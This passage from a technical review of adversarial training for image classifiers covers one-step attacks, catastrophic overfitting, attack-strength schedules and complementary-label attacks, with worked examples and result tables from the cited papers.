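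In the earlier four-class example, the cross-entropy gradient was (−0.25, 0.60) and the margin direction was (1, 1). The dog and cat probabilities were 0.25 and 0.50, which gives the extra term a weight of one third. The combined gradient is therefore about (0.08, 0.93), and its sign step raises both pixel values, as a margin attack would. When the model is confident, both terms have very small gradients, while the plain margin does not.

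GPT-5.4 also changed the training loss. It added the cross-entropy on the original image, a target that mixes the true label with the model's own prediction on that image, and a margin penalty. It also gave more weight to examples that the model classified with low confidence or a small margin. The expert reviewers considered this the most distinctive of the five methods and noted that only GPT-5.4's method explicitly accounted for the logit margin.

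Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus kept the KL attack of TRADES and changed the training loss. Its loss combined the cross-entropy on the original image, the cross-entropy on the perturbed image and the KL divergence, with the last two weighted by the lack of confidence of the model being trained on the perturbed image. According to Lyu and colleagues, this method was the best of the five on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the worst on MNIST. The reviewers thought the weighting caused this difference by helping on the harder datasets but making training on MNIST unstable.

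The benchmark scores each submission as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of the attack loss. A simple experiment is still missing for GPT-5.4's loss, which is to train a model with that loss for the attack and the standard loss for training, then compare its robustness under AutoAttack with that of models trained on cross-entropy and margin attacks.

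## Attack strength during training: steps, radius and schedule

Training attacks that maximise the same loss can differ in strength, depending on their radius, the number and size of their steps, and how these settings change during training. Each extra step adds computation, so researchers have long tried to train with a single step.

### One-step attacks and label leaking

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient at the original image and moves every pixel value by the full radius:

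δ = ε · sign( ∇_x ℓ(f_θ(x), y) )

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on one-step attacks. Their preferred version pushed each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Against this attack at a radius of 16/255, the adversarially trained network was 73.9% accurate and an ordinary network was 29.5% accurate. But when the attacker took many small steps towards the same class, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 1.5%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 0.7%.

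After training on FGSM, which uses the true label, the network classified 86% to 89% of FGSM images correctly but only 76.6% of unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They define an image's label as leaked if the model classifies the image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when the attack does not. They think a single step changes the image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to recognise the label from the change.

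The effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the true label. The paper therefore recommends attacking the model's own predicted label, or maximising the cross-entropy between its outputs on the original and perturbed images. The same perturbations maximise this cross-entropy and the KL divergence used in the TRADES attack, since the two losses differ only by a constant.

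### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can still produce robust models. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) started the attack at a random point in the permitted region, took one step in the direction of the gradient's sign and clipped the perturbation to the radius. They trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Starting point | Step size | Unaltered images | 50-step PGD |
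|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Wong and colleagues describe training with a random start as just as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with the 45.80% robust accuracy that Madry and colleagues reported in 2017, but Wong and colleagues' own seven-step PGD model did better. It reached 50.69% with the same accelerated training methods, though it took 69 minutes to train instead of 12.

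The two models with 0.00% robust accuracy had been fairly robust earlier in training, but lost that robustness within a couple of epochs. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training before the collapse gave robust accuracies of 38.86% and 40.38%, but the resulting models classified only about 71% of unaltered images correctly.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, 2020) recorded one such collapse around epoch 23 of FGSM training. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. After that, the training attack rarely caused errors, so the model was in effect training on harmless images.

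Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the same kind of run batch by batch. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255 did not detect the collapse, and robust accuracy under that attack climbed to 86%. Monitoring one-step training therefore requires a reasonably strong attack.

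### The loss stops being locally linear

FGSM finds the worst perturbation when the loss is linear across the permitted region, because the gradient is then the same everywhere. On a curved loss, the full step can overshoot. Suppose the loss rises by 4t(1 − t) along the attack's direction, where t is the fraction of the radius travelled. The rise is largest halfway, and a full step brings the loss back to its starting value. FGSM takes only the full step, so it can miss an adversarial example at the halfway point.

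Training encourages such curvature because the curvature lowers the loss at the only perturbed point that the model trains on. Wong and colleagues saw signs of this in a collapsed model, where PGD's successful perturbations tended to lie between the original pixel values and the edge of the permitted range. On a robust model, they lay near the edge.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a random point η near it:

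E[ cos( ∇_x ℓ(x, y), ∇_x ℓ(x + η, y) ) ]

The alignment is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. They also prove that a wide network with one convolutional layer has an alignment of at least 0.5 at its random initialisation, which helps explain why FGSM works at first.

After the collapse, one filter in a four-filter network had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

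Some warning signs appear shortly before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a few "abnormal" training examples, whose loss falls when the attack tries to raise it. In the curve above, this would happen if the peak came before the halfway point. Penalising the change in the model's output on these examples prevented the collapse. Pan found that the cosine between the one-step and PGD attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, a drop that measurements taken once per epoch miss.

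Local nonlinearity explains why the attack fails, but not why training doesn't undo the damage. Pan evaluated models at points on the straight line between the current weights and their running average, which stayed robust through the collapse. After the collapse, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along this line, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its value. Because the training loss has almost no slope along the line, gradient descent does little to push the weights back. Pan's theoretical argument for this is informal, but the measurements support it for this run.

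*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to the attack's perturbation, which it compares to a backdoor trigger (a planted pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer). On this view, catastrophic overfitting is closely related to label leaking, because in both cases the model responds to the attack's pattern.

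### Random starts and gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps by making the training examples more varied. FGSM only produces perturbations at the corners of the permitted region, where every pixel value has moved by exactly ε, while a random start also produces points in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by restricting ten-step PGD to the corners. The resulting model had 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so the added variety does not explain why a random start helps.

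They attribute the benefit to shorter perturbations, over which a linear approximation is more accurate. With a random start and a step of α, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value is

√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

For a radius of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, this is about 7.1/255. With a step of 16/255, it is the full 8/255, because every pixel value ends up at the edge, as in FGSM. That would explain the second zero in the table. A direct test is consistent with this explanation, since FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% without a random start and 45.60% with one. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) likewise found no collapse with a step of 4/255.

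Shorter perturbations only move the problem to a larger radius. With a random start, one-step training on CIFAR-10 worked up to a radius of 9/255 and collapsed at 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore add a penalty called GradAlign to the training loss. It equals a weight times one minus the gradient alignment. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD for models trained without early stopping and tested at the radius used in training.

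| Training attack | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevents the collapse at both radii, but it leaves FGSM between two and five points behind ten-step PGD. At 8/255, it still outperforms the random start under AutoAttack, by 44.54% to 42.80%. The penalty makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM, which cancels much of the time saved by using a single step.

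The explanation based on perturbation length fits ImageNet less well. At a radius of 6/255, training with a random start collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy, but plain FGSM, whose perturbations are longer, kept 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these runs with other random seeds.

### Recent one-step methods

Later work also adapts the attack to each image. In its review of one-step methods, *SORA* (2026) describes a 2025 method that sets each image's step size based on the similarity between the random starting noise and the gradient. Jie-Chao Zhao and colleagues call this an adaptive similarity step size.

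Pan leaves the attack unchanged and adjusts the weights. At the end of each epoch, the algorithm measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the algorithm replaces the current weights with their running average. The underlying method also penalises differences between the logits on original and attacked images. Pan compares it under AutoAttack with 19 other fast methods, some of which are in the table.

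| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| Guided Adversarial Training | 49.15% | 22.06% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |

Plain FGSM scores above zero because the comparison uses each run's best checkpoint. The two multi-step rows differ by six points on CIFAR-10, so comparing attacks can easily mislead if only one model uses averaged weights. NuAT, which penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs across a whole batch, does well on CIFAR-10 but fails on CIFAR-100 with the same kind of penalty.

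Two of four CIFAR-10 runs of Pan's method collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it, although the reset took effect in only one of them. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters greatly. On one random seed, a threshold of eight points gave 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a threshold of ten gave 7.94% because the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated. The reset cannot help plain FGSM training, because there the average loses its robustness too.

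### How many steps are enough

In the table of GradAlign results, the benefit of extra steps shrinks quickly once training is stable. At 8/255, going from two steps to ten added 1.6 points. At 16/255, two-step training collapsed in some runs, and using ten steps added 23 points. A larger region leaves more room for the loss to curve, so the number of steps needed depends on the radius.

Gowal and colleagues found no significant improvement beyond ten steps at 8/255, and warned that using fewer than seven often causes gradient masking unless one takes special care. Ten steps are still a common choice. For example, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) train all their models with ten steps at a constant radius of 8/255 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*.

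### Training with a larger radius

The training radius can differ from the test radius. Gowal and colleagues trained models with radii 10% and 20% larger than usual and tested every model at 8/255, using the stronger test from their comparison of attack losses.

| Training radius | Unaltered images | Stronger test | Unaltered, extra data | Stronger test, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
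| 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |

Without extra data, training with the largest radius raises robust accuracy by 1.01 points, about four times the ±0.23 spread between repeated runs. This brings standard adversarial training to within 0.10 points of TRADES. With extra data, the gain is 0.36 points, less than twice the spread, and TRADES still has higher robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues found no similar gains from enlarging the radius for TRADES, perhaps because TRADES already controls the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

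Increasing the radius lowers ordinary accuracy most clearly with extra data, by 0.77 and then 1.54 points. Without extra data, the drop is 2.72 points at 8.8/255 but only 1.25 at 9.6/255. Ordinary accuracy varied by ±1.20 between repeated runs in this setting, so the figures don't establish that 8.8/255 reduces it more than 9.6/255. Much larger radii reduce ordinary accuracy severely. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion doubled the radius of ten-step PGD training to 16/255, it fell from 81.88% to 60.28%.

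Training with one fixed radius can also leave a model robust only to attacks of that radius. Kurakin and colleagues found this with one-step training, so they drew a new radius between 0 and 16/255 for each image.

### Why a strong attack can hurt early in training

At the start of training, a network has not yet learned features that could withstand a strong attack. A linear classifier with two equally common classes shows the difficulty. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score w·x. The worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ radius of ε gives a logistic loss of

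log( 1 + e^(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁) )

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose that training starts from w = 0 and that feature i has an average product with the label, E[y x_i], of 0.10. Increasing its weight lowers the average loss at a rate of (0.10 − ε)/2. The rate is 0.05 without an attack and 0.01 at a radius of 0.08. At 0.10 or more, increasing the weight no longer helps, and if this is true of every feature, the model keeps giving the same output for all inputs.

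When the attack radius is large enough, the best solution for a linear model is a constant output. A neural network may have a much better solution that training fails to reach from its starting point. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Chen Liu et al., 2020) finds that larger radii make the training loss more sharply curved and its gradients less consistent, so training takes longer to leave the poor region around the random initialisation. The paper proposes starting with a small radius and increasing it, then repeating this cycle several times during training.

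Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained models on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and raised the radius from zero over the first five epochs to keep the models from predicting the same class for every image. Even so, this happened at 12/255 to all five models trained with "free" adversarial training, which uses each gradient to update both the image and the weights.

Starting with weak or no attacks does not always help, however. Kurakin and colleagues delayed the attacks in their ImageNet training by up to 40,000 of about 150,000 iterations. A delay of 10,000 made no significant difference, and longer delays lowered accuracy under large perturbations by up to four points. They used one-step attacks and left half of each batch unaltered, so the early attacks may have been too mild to do harm.

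### The first-order stationary condition

A schedule needs some way to measure how well an attack has maximised its loss. Yisen Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, use the first-order stationary condition. For a perturbation δ, with g the gradient of the attack loss at x + δ, it is

c(δ) = max_{‖δ′‖∞ ≤ ε} ⟨δ′ − δ, g⟩ = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The value c is the largest further increase in the loss that the gradient promises within the permitted region, if the loss continued in a straight line. It is never negative, and smaller values mean a better-converged attack.

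For an image with two pixel values, a radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale and a gradient of (0.02, −0.01), c is 8 × 0.03 = 0.24 before either value has moved. Moving the first value to its upper limit lowers c to 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08. Moving the second to its lower limit as well brings c to zero, because neither value can move further in a direction that raises the loss. A zero gradient also makes c zero.

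A small c shows only that the search can raise the loss little further by following the local gradient. The search may have stopped at a local maximum where the loss is still low, and the model may still classify the image correctly. With cross-entropy, c can be almost zero even at the unaltered image if the model is very confident, because the gradient is then tiny. The condition therefore measures convergence and is by itself a poor guide to whether the example will be useful.

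Wang and colleagues found that well-converged adversarial examples matter most late in training and can reduce robustness if used from the start. Their method, dynamic adversarial training (DART), runs PGD on each image until c, which measures how far the attack is from convergence, falls below a threshold. The threshold starts high and drops to zero during training, so attacks are weak at first and nearly converged later.

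### Curricula, friendly examples and per-example radii

Curriculum adversarial training, which Cai and colleagues introduced in 2018, increases the number of PGD steps instead. The model trains on attacks of one strength until its accuracy against them stops improving, and then the attack gets another step. Researchers have similarly raised the attack budget during training with labels that name only a class the image does not belong to.

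Friendly adversarial training, introduced by Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues in 2020, stops the attack on each image soon after the model misclassifies it. The method aims to use the perturbed image with the lowest loss among those that the model gets wrong by a chosen amount. An image near the decision boundary may need one attack step, while one farther from it may need all ten. As the model becomes more robust, more images need the full attack, so the average attack strength rises without a schedule.

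*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with a fairly large network. The middle columns show accuracy under 20-step PGD and under Carlini and Wagner's margin attack.

| Training method | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | Margin attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2017 result | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% | – |
| Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% | – |
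| DART | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% | – |
| Friendly | 87.97% | 49.86% | 48.65% | 47.48% |
| PGD, early stopping | 85.17% | 55.08% | 53.91% | 51.69% |
| LAS-AT | 86.23% | 56.49% | 55.73% | 53.58% |

All three hand-designed schedules compare more favorably with the 2017 result under PGD than under the margin attack. Curriculum training leads it by 0.26 points under PGD but trails it by 4.52 under the margin attack. DART's lead shrinks from 2.90 points to 0.47, and friendly training's lead shrinks from 4.06 to 1.85.

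Even these gains depend on an old baseline. PGD training with early stopping is at least five points more robust than any of the three under both attacks, and it beats friendly training by 4.21 points under AutoAttack. Friendly training has the highest accuracy on unaltered images. Since its examples stay close to the decision boundary, it seems to trade robustness for accuracy much as training with a smaller radius does.

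In a related approach, Balaji and colleagues proposed in 2019 to give each image its own radius, increasing it when the model withstands the current attack and reducing it when the model fails. This is meant to avoid perturbing images near a natural class boundary so far that the model has to give up ordinary accuracy on them. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues still considered the choice of radius largely unexplored.

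Geometry-aware training instead weights examples by their distance from the decision boundary. In Jia's comparison, it kept 59.54% accuracy under 20-step PGD, more than four points above early-stopped PGD training. Under AutoAttack it kept only 40.30%, more than eleven points below early-stopped PGD training.

### Learned attack strategies

In LAS-AT (adversarial training with a learnable attack strategy), a second network sets the attack's radius between 3/255 and 15/255, its step size between 1/255 and 6/255, and its number of steps between 3 and 15 for each image. PGD then uses these settings to make the training example for the classifier.

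Jia and colleagues train the second network to favour settings that do three things:

- raise the classifier's loss on the attacked image;
- leave the classifier more robust to ordinary ten-step PGD after one trial update on that image;
- leave it accurate on the unaltered image after the same update.

The second network is trained with REINFORCE, which makes randomly chosen settings more probable when they score well, because choices such as the number of steps have no gradient. On a smaller network, rewarding settings only for raising the classifier's loss gave 49.06% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the other two goals, which reward settings for what the classifier learns, raised this slightly to 49.89%. Training took 365 minutes with infrequent updates of the second network, compared with 261 for ordinary PGD training.

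Under AutoAttack, LAS-AT is still 1.89 points more accurate than early-stopped PGD training. Adding it to TRADES raises accuracy from 53.40% to 54.15%, and adding it to AWP, a method that also perturbs the weights during training, raises it from 53.90% to 55.52%. With a much larger network, LAS-AT and AWP together reached 57.61%, compared with the 57.20% that Gowal and colleagues had achieved with the same architecture.

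It is less certain how much of this improvement comes from adapting the attack to each image. The second network chose a wide mix of radii at first and mostly large ones near the end. Gowal and colleagues gained about a point by using a constant radius of 9.6/255, so part of the improvement may come from the larger radii alone. A fairer control would use one schedule of radii for all images, matching LAS-AT's average radius at each stage.

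### Attack strength and robust overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting, which a weak training attack can cause, destroys robustness almost at once. Robust overfitting reduces it gradually, even when a ten-step training attack keeps working. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed robust overfitting without catastrophic overfitting. With GradAlign, one-step training did not collapse even after 200 epochs, but training for more than 30 epochs still made the model slightly less robust on test images.

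*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that robust overfitting and catastrophic collapse both involve losing features that several classes share. The model gradually relies less on these features during robust overfitting, and it has lost almost all of them after a catastrophic collapse. The evidence is a correlation between the features and robustness, so their disappearance could be a symptom rather than a cause in both cases.

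A stronger attack does not prevent robust overfitting and may even cause it. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Chaojian Yu and colleagues (2022) found robust overfitting when they trained with a strong attack but not with a weak one. By removing groups of training examples, they traced the overfitting to some of the examples on which the model already had low loss. Raising the loss on such examples reduced the overfitting, which suggests that an attack of uniform strength is too weak for some images by the end of training.

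Schedules that strengthen the attack as the model improves have a similar effect, which could be part of why LAS-AT helps. Jia and colleagues did not report how far its robustness falls between the best and last checkpoints, so their results cannot confirm this. Averaging the weights is a simpler remedy. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, it added 1.41 points of robust accuracy, more than training with the largest radius did. It also kept accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

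## Attacks built from complementary labels

A cross-entropy attack lowers the probability of the true class, so the attacker has to know which class that is. A complementary label gives much less information, naming only one class that the image does not belong to, such as "not a truck" for a photograph of a cat. *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studies adversarial training in which every label is complementary. The obvious approach, using an existing complementary-label loss for both the attack and the parameter update, failed on three of the paper's four datasets.

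### Learning from labels that are all wrong

*Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) proposed these labels as a cheaper form of annotation, because annotators do not have to search a long list for the right class. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple way to collect them. The system picks a class at random and asks a worker whether the image belongs to it. If the worker answers no, the class becomes the image's complementary label. The paper also suggests using complementary labels in surveys on private matters, where the database would store only an answer that does not apply to the respondent.

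Zhou and colleagues assume that the complementary label ȳ is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong classes. With ten equally common classes, a true label carries about 3.3 bits of information and a complementary label about 0.15.

A model can still learn the true classes. The 2018 paper converts any ordinary loss ℓ into a loss for complementary labels:

ℓ̄(ȳ) = Σ_j ℓ(j) − (K − 1) ℓ(ȳ)

Here ℓ(j) is the loss the model would have if j were the true class. The average of (K − 1) ℓ(ȳ) over all the wrong classes ȳ equals the sum of the wrong-class losses. Subtracting that from the sum over all classes leaves ℓ(y), the ordinary loss for the true class. Researchers call ℓ̄ the backward-corrected loss because the derivation inverts the matrix that gives the probability of each complementary label for each true label.

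Suppose a model gives a cat image probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.30 for dog, 0.20 for deer and 0.10 for truck. With cross-entropy as the ordinary loss, the backward-corrected loss is 2.42 if the complementary label is dog, 1.20 if it is deer and −0.88 if it is truck. The average is 0.92, which is −log 0.40.

The negative value indicates a problem, because the loss for "not a truck" falls without limit as the truck probability approaches zero. When Ishida and colleagues trained a linear model on MNIST, the average loss dropped below zero after about 100 epochs, and test accuracy peaked at about the same time. With a more flexible network, the loss became negative much sooner. One of their corrections sets any class's share of the loss to zero when that share becomes negative.

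Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, traced this overfitting to each image keeping a single label. When they drew a new complementary label for every image in each epoch, the loss no longer stayed below zero.

### One label per image changes the inner problem

For any perturbed image, the backward-corrected loss averaged over the possible labels equals the ordinary loss. An attacker who maximises this average therefore finds the same worst perturbation as one who has the true label. Zhou and colleagues use this result to prove that adversarial training with complementary labels matches ordinary adversarial training in expectation.

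In practice, the attacker has one label and maximises the loss for that label alone. Suppose that a perturbation changes the cat image's probabilities as follows:

| | Cat | Dog | Deer | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The perturbation raises the backward-corrected loss for the label "not a truck" from −0.88 to 3.69. It lowers the loss for each of the other two possible labels to −0.47, and the average over the three labels stays at 0.92. An attacker who knows only "not a truck" therefore gains 4.56, while one who could maximise the average would gain nothing.

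Zhou and colleagues blame the mismatch on the limited number of labels. It matters where the extra labels go, which a short argument missing from their paper makes clear. The average of several separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average:

E_ȳ [ max_δ ℓ̄(ȳ, x + δ) ] ≥ max_δ E_ȳ [ ℓ̄(ȳ, x + δ) ]

With one label per image, training approaches the left-hand side as the number of images grows. Adding more images with one label each therefore doesn't close the gap, but adding more labels to each image does.

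### A targeted attack on the named wrong class

Most of the losses that Zhou and colleagues tested avoid the backward correction and train the model to put its probability on the classes other than ȳ. FORWARD comes from Yu and colleagues (2018), SCL_NL from Kim and colleagues (2019), SCL_EXP from Chou and colleagues, and EXP and LOG from *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019). With ten classes and uniform labels, these losses reduce to the forms below. The last two columns give each loss's slope with respect to p_ȳ.

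| Loss | Form | Slope at p_ȳ = 0.1 | Slope at p_ȳ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORWARD | −log(1 − p_ȳ) + log 9 | 1.1 | 10 |
| SCL_NL | −log(1 − p_ȳ) | 1.1 | 10 |
| LOG | −9 log(1 − p_ȳ) | 10 | 90 |
| SCL_EXP | e^(p_ȳ) | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| EXP | 9 e^(p_ȳ − 1) | 3.7 | 8.1 |

Since 1 − p_ȳ is the summed probability of all the other classes, an attacker who maximises −log Σ_{j≠ȳ} p_j is raising p_ȳ. Zhou and colleagues do not work out the gradient, but the chain rule gives

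∇(−log Σ_{j≠ȳ} p_j) = [p_ȳ / (1 − p_ȳ)] · Σ_{j≠ȳ} p_j ∇(z_ȳ − z_j)

The sum on the right is the gradient of log p_ȳ, which a targeted cross-entropy attack on class ȳ would follow. Given the label "not a truck", the attack pushes the model toward predicting a truck.

In the cat example, the perturbation that raises the truck probability to 0.40 increases the loss from −log 0.90 = 0.105 to −log 0.60 = 0.511, even though the cat probability does not fall. Another perturbation might give probabilities of 0.20 for cat, 0.60 for dog, 0.10 for deer and 0.10 for truck. The model would then clearly misclassify the cat as a dog, but the loss would still be 0.105, so the attacker would have no reason to choose this perturbation.

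### Five losses, one attack

All five losses in the table depend only on p_ȳ and increase with it, so their input gradients point in the same direction. Given the same model, image and random start, PGD with sign steps would therefore produce the same perturbed image with any of them. This consequence is also absent from the paper. It means the five losses can produce different trained models only through the parameter update, where the size of each image's gradient matters.

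FORWARD and SCL_NL differ by a constant, so their updates are identical, and Zhou and colleagues gave them the same learning rates. Yet on MNIST, accuracy under AutoAttack was 85.41% for FORWARD (standard deviation 3.69 points) and 75.98% for SCL_NL (18.29 points). Unless the implementations differ in some other way, this nine-point gap is random variation between training runs. Chou and colleagues found almost exactly the same gradient errors for the two losses in ordinary training.

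The logarithmic and exponential losses have different updates. Under AutoAttack on MNIST, SCL_EXP and EXP reached only 10.47% and 10.99% accuracy, about as good as guessing, while LOG reached 84.88%. The exponential losses may do worse because they give the model little correction on images where the attack succeeded. When an attack has pushed p_ȳ to 0.99, the derivative with respect to the logit of ȳ is 0.99 for SCL_NL but only 0.027 for SCL_EXP. The learning rates also differed, so this explanation needs a separate test.

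A more elaborate loss can leave the attack's target unchanged. Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Discriminative Complementary-Label Learning with Weighted Loss*, apply a second softmax to 1 − p_j and train the model to choose ȳ from the result. The unweighted loss equals p_ȳ + log Σ_j e^(−p_j), so it also depends slightly on the other classes. In the cat example, it rises by 0.305 when the truck probability goes to 0.40 and by 0.013 when the dog probability goes to 0.60, so an attack on this loss would still aim mainly for truck.

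The backward-corrected loss, which Zhou and colleagues call FREE when they use it without a correction, gives a different attack. With cross-entropy as the ordinary loss, its gradient is

∇ℓ̄(ȳ) = Σ_{j≠ȳ} (1 − p_j) ∇(z_ȳ − z_j)

The backward-corrected loss gives the least weight to the comparison that matters most to an attacker. Suppose a ten-class model gives cat a probability of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. An attack on the summed probability puts 92% of its weight on raising truck relative to cat. The backward-corrected attack puts about 1% there and the rest on raising truck relative to the other eight wrong classes, which the model would not have predicted anyway.

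### How random the attack is

Zhou and colleagues write that the inner maximisation "may serve as a random attacker without prior knowledge". This description fits the choice of target, because with ten classes ȳ has a one-in-nine chance of being the runner-up, the class that an attacker with the true label would usually find easiest to reach. For the other eight-ninths of the images, the attack targets a class it may be unable to reach, even when a small step towards the runner-up would cause an error.

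The perturbation follows the gradient towards the complementary label ȳ, and because that label never changes, it pushes the image towards the same class in every epoch. An error is guaranteed once the summed-probability loss −log(1 − p_ȳ) exceeds log 2, or 0.69, because ȳ then has more than half of the probability. For cross-entropy on the true label, the threshold with ten classes is 2.30.

How much the attack lowers the true class's probability depends on the model's current prediction, because the gradient raises ȳ relative to each other class in proportion to that class's probability. If the true class is cat and the model mostly predicts it, the attack mostly lowers cat's probability. But if the model gives dog 0.80, cat 0.10, and deer and truck 0.05 each, an attack towards truck mostly lowers dog's probability, and some of what dog loses can go to cat. In this second case, if every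 logit responded to the input independently and equally strongly, the first small step would make the model more confident in cat.

This would happen most often early in training, when the model's top prediction is frequently wrong. At that stage, the attack can make an image easier to classify, and a better search for the maximum would not fix this.

An unlikely attack target does not necessarily ruin training by itself. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet models learned to resist one-step attacks towards the least likely class, although the parameter updates used true labels.

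### What happens inside the failed runs

Zhou and colleagues examined the failures on Kuzushiji, a set of cursive Japanese characters in ten classes with the same format as MNIST. They compared training on LOG with adversarial training on true labels, examining the parameter updates and the attacks separately.

To study the updates, the paper measured how much the gradient direction varied across the images in a batch of 256. With LOG, the variance was close to its maximum, so the images' gradients largely cancelled one another. The gradients reaching the network's first layer were also tiny early in training, although the last layer still received some signal. The paper compares this with Chen Liu and colleagues' conjecture that a large attack radius leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

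A calculation outside the paper shows that some of the cancellation comes from the labels alone. An untrained ten-class model gives every class a probability of 0.10. One complementary label then produces a gradient that lowers the logit for ȳ and slightly raises the other logits. Averaging over the nine possible labels for an image gives a gradient that points in the same direction as the ordinary cross-entropy gradient but is only one ninth as long as the gradient from a single label. The averaged gradient is 1/81 as long as the cross-entropy gradient for SCL_NL, and 1/9 as long for LOG, which has an extra factor of nine.

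Noisy labels cannot be the whole cause, since LOG trains well on the same labels when there is no attack. Chou and colleagues measured gradient errors without attacks, on a CIFAR-10 network updated only with true labels. The variance was 0.101 for the backward-corrected loss and 0.000011 for SCL_NL. FREE therefore has high variance even without an attack, but the summed-probability losses do not, so the attack must add much of the difficulty for them. The theorem on matching in expectation does not explain why LOG fails either, because it covers only the backward-corrected loss.

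It is also uncertain whether the vanishing gradients cause the failure. Many failed models had exactly 10.00% accuracy on unaltered Kuzushiji images, which a model gets by giving the same answer every time. A network whose output no longer depends on its input will have little gradient in its first layer, whatever made it collapse.

Zhou and colleagues tested the attacks by training a model on true labels and attacking it during training with each loss. They compared the signs of the input gradients with those from a true-label attack, measured the distance between the resulting images, and checked how far the true class's probability fell. The complementary-label attacks did worse on all three measures than attacks made with the method Zhou and colleagues proposed. The fall in probability is the most relevant measure, because an attack can differ from the true-label attack and still be strong.

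### A growing radius and a guessed label

Their remedy has two parts. The first, the warm-up attack, raises the radius gradually from zero. After E_i epochs without attacks, the radius in epoch e of the schedule is

ε_e = (ε/2) · (1 − cos(π · min(e/E_s, 1)))

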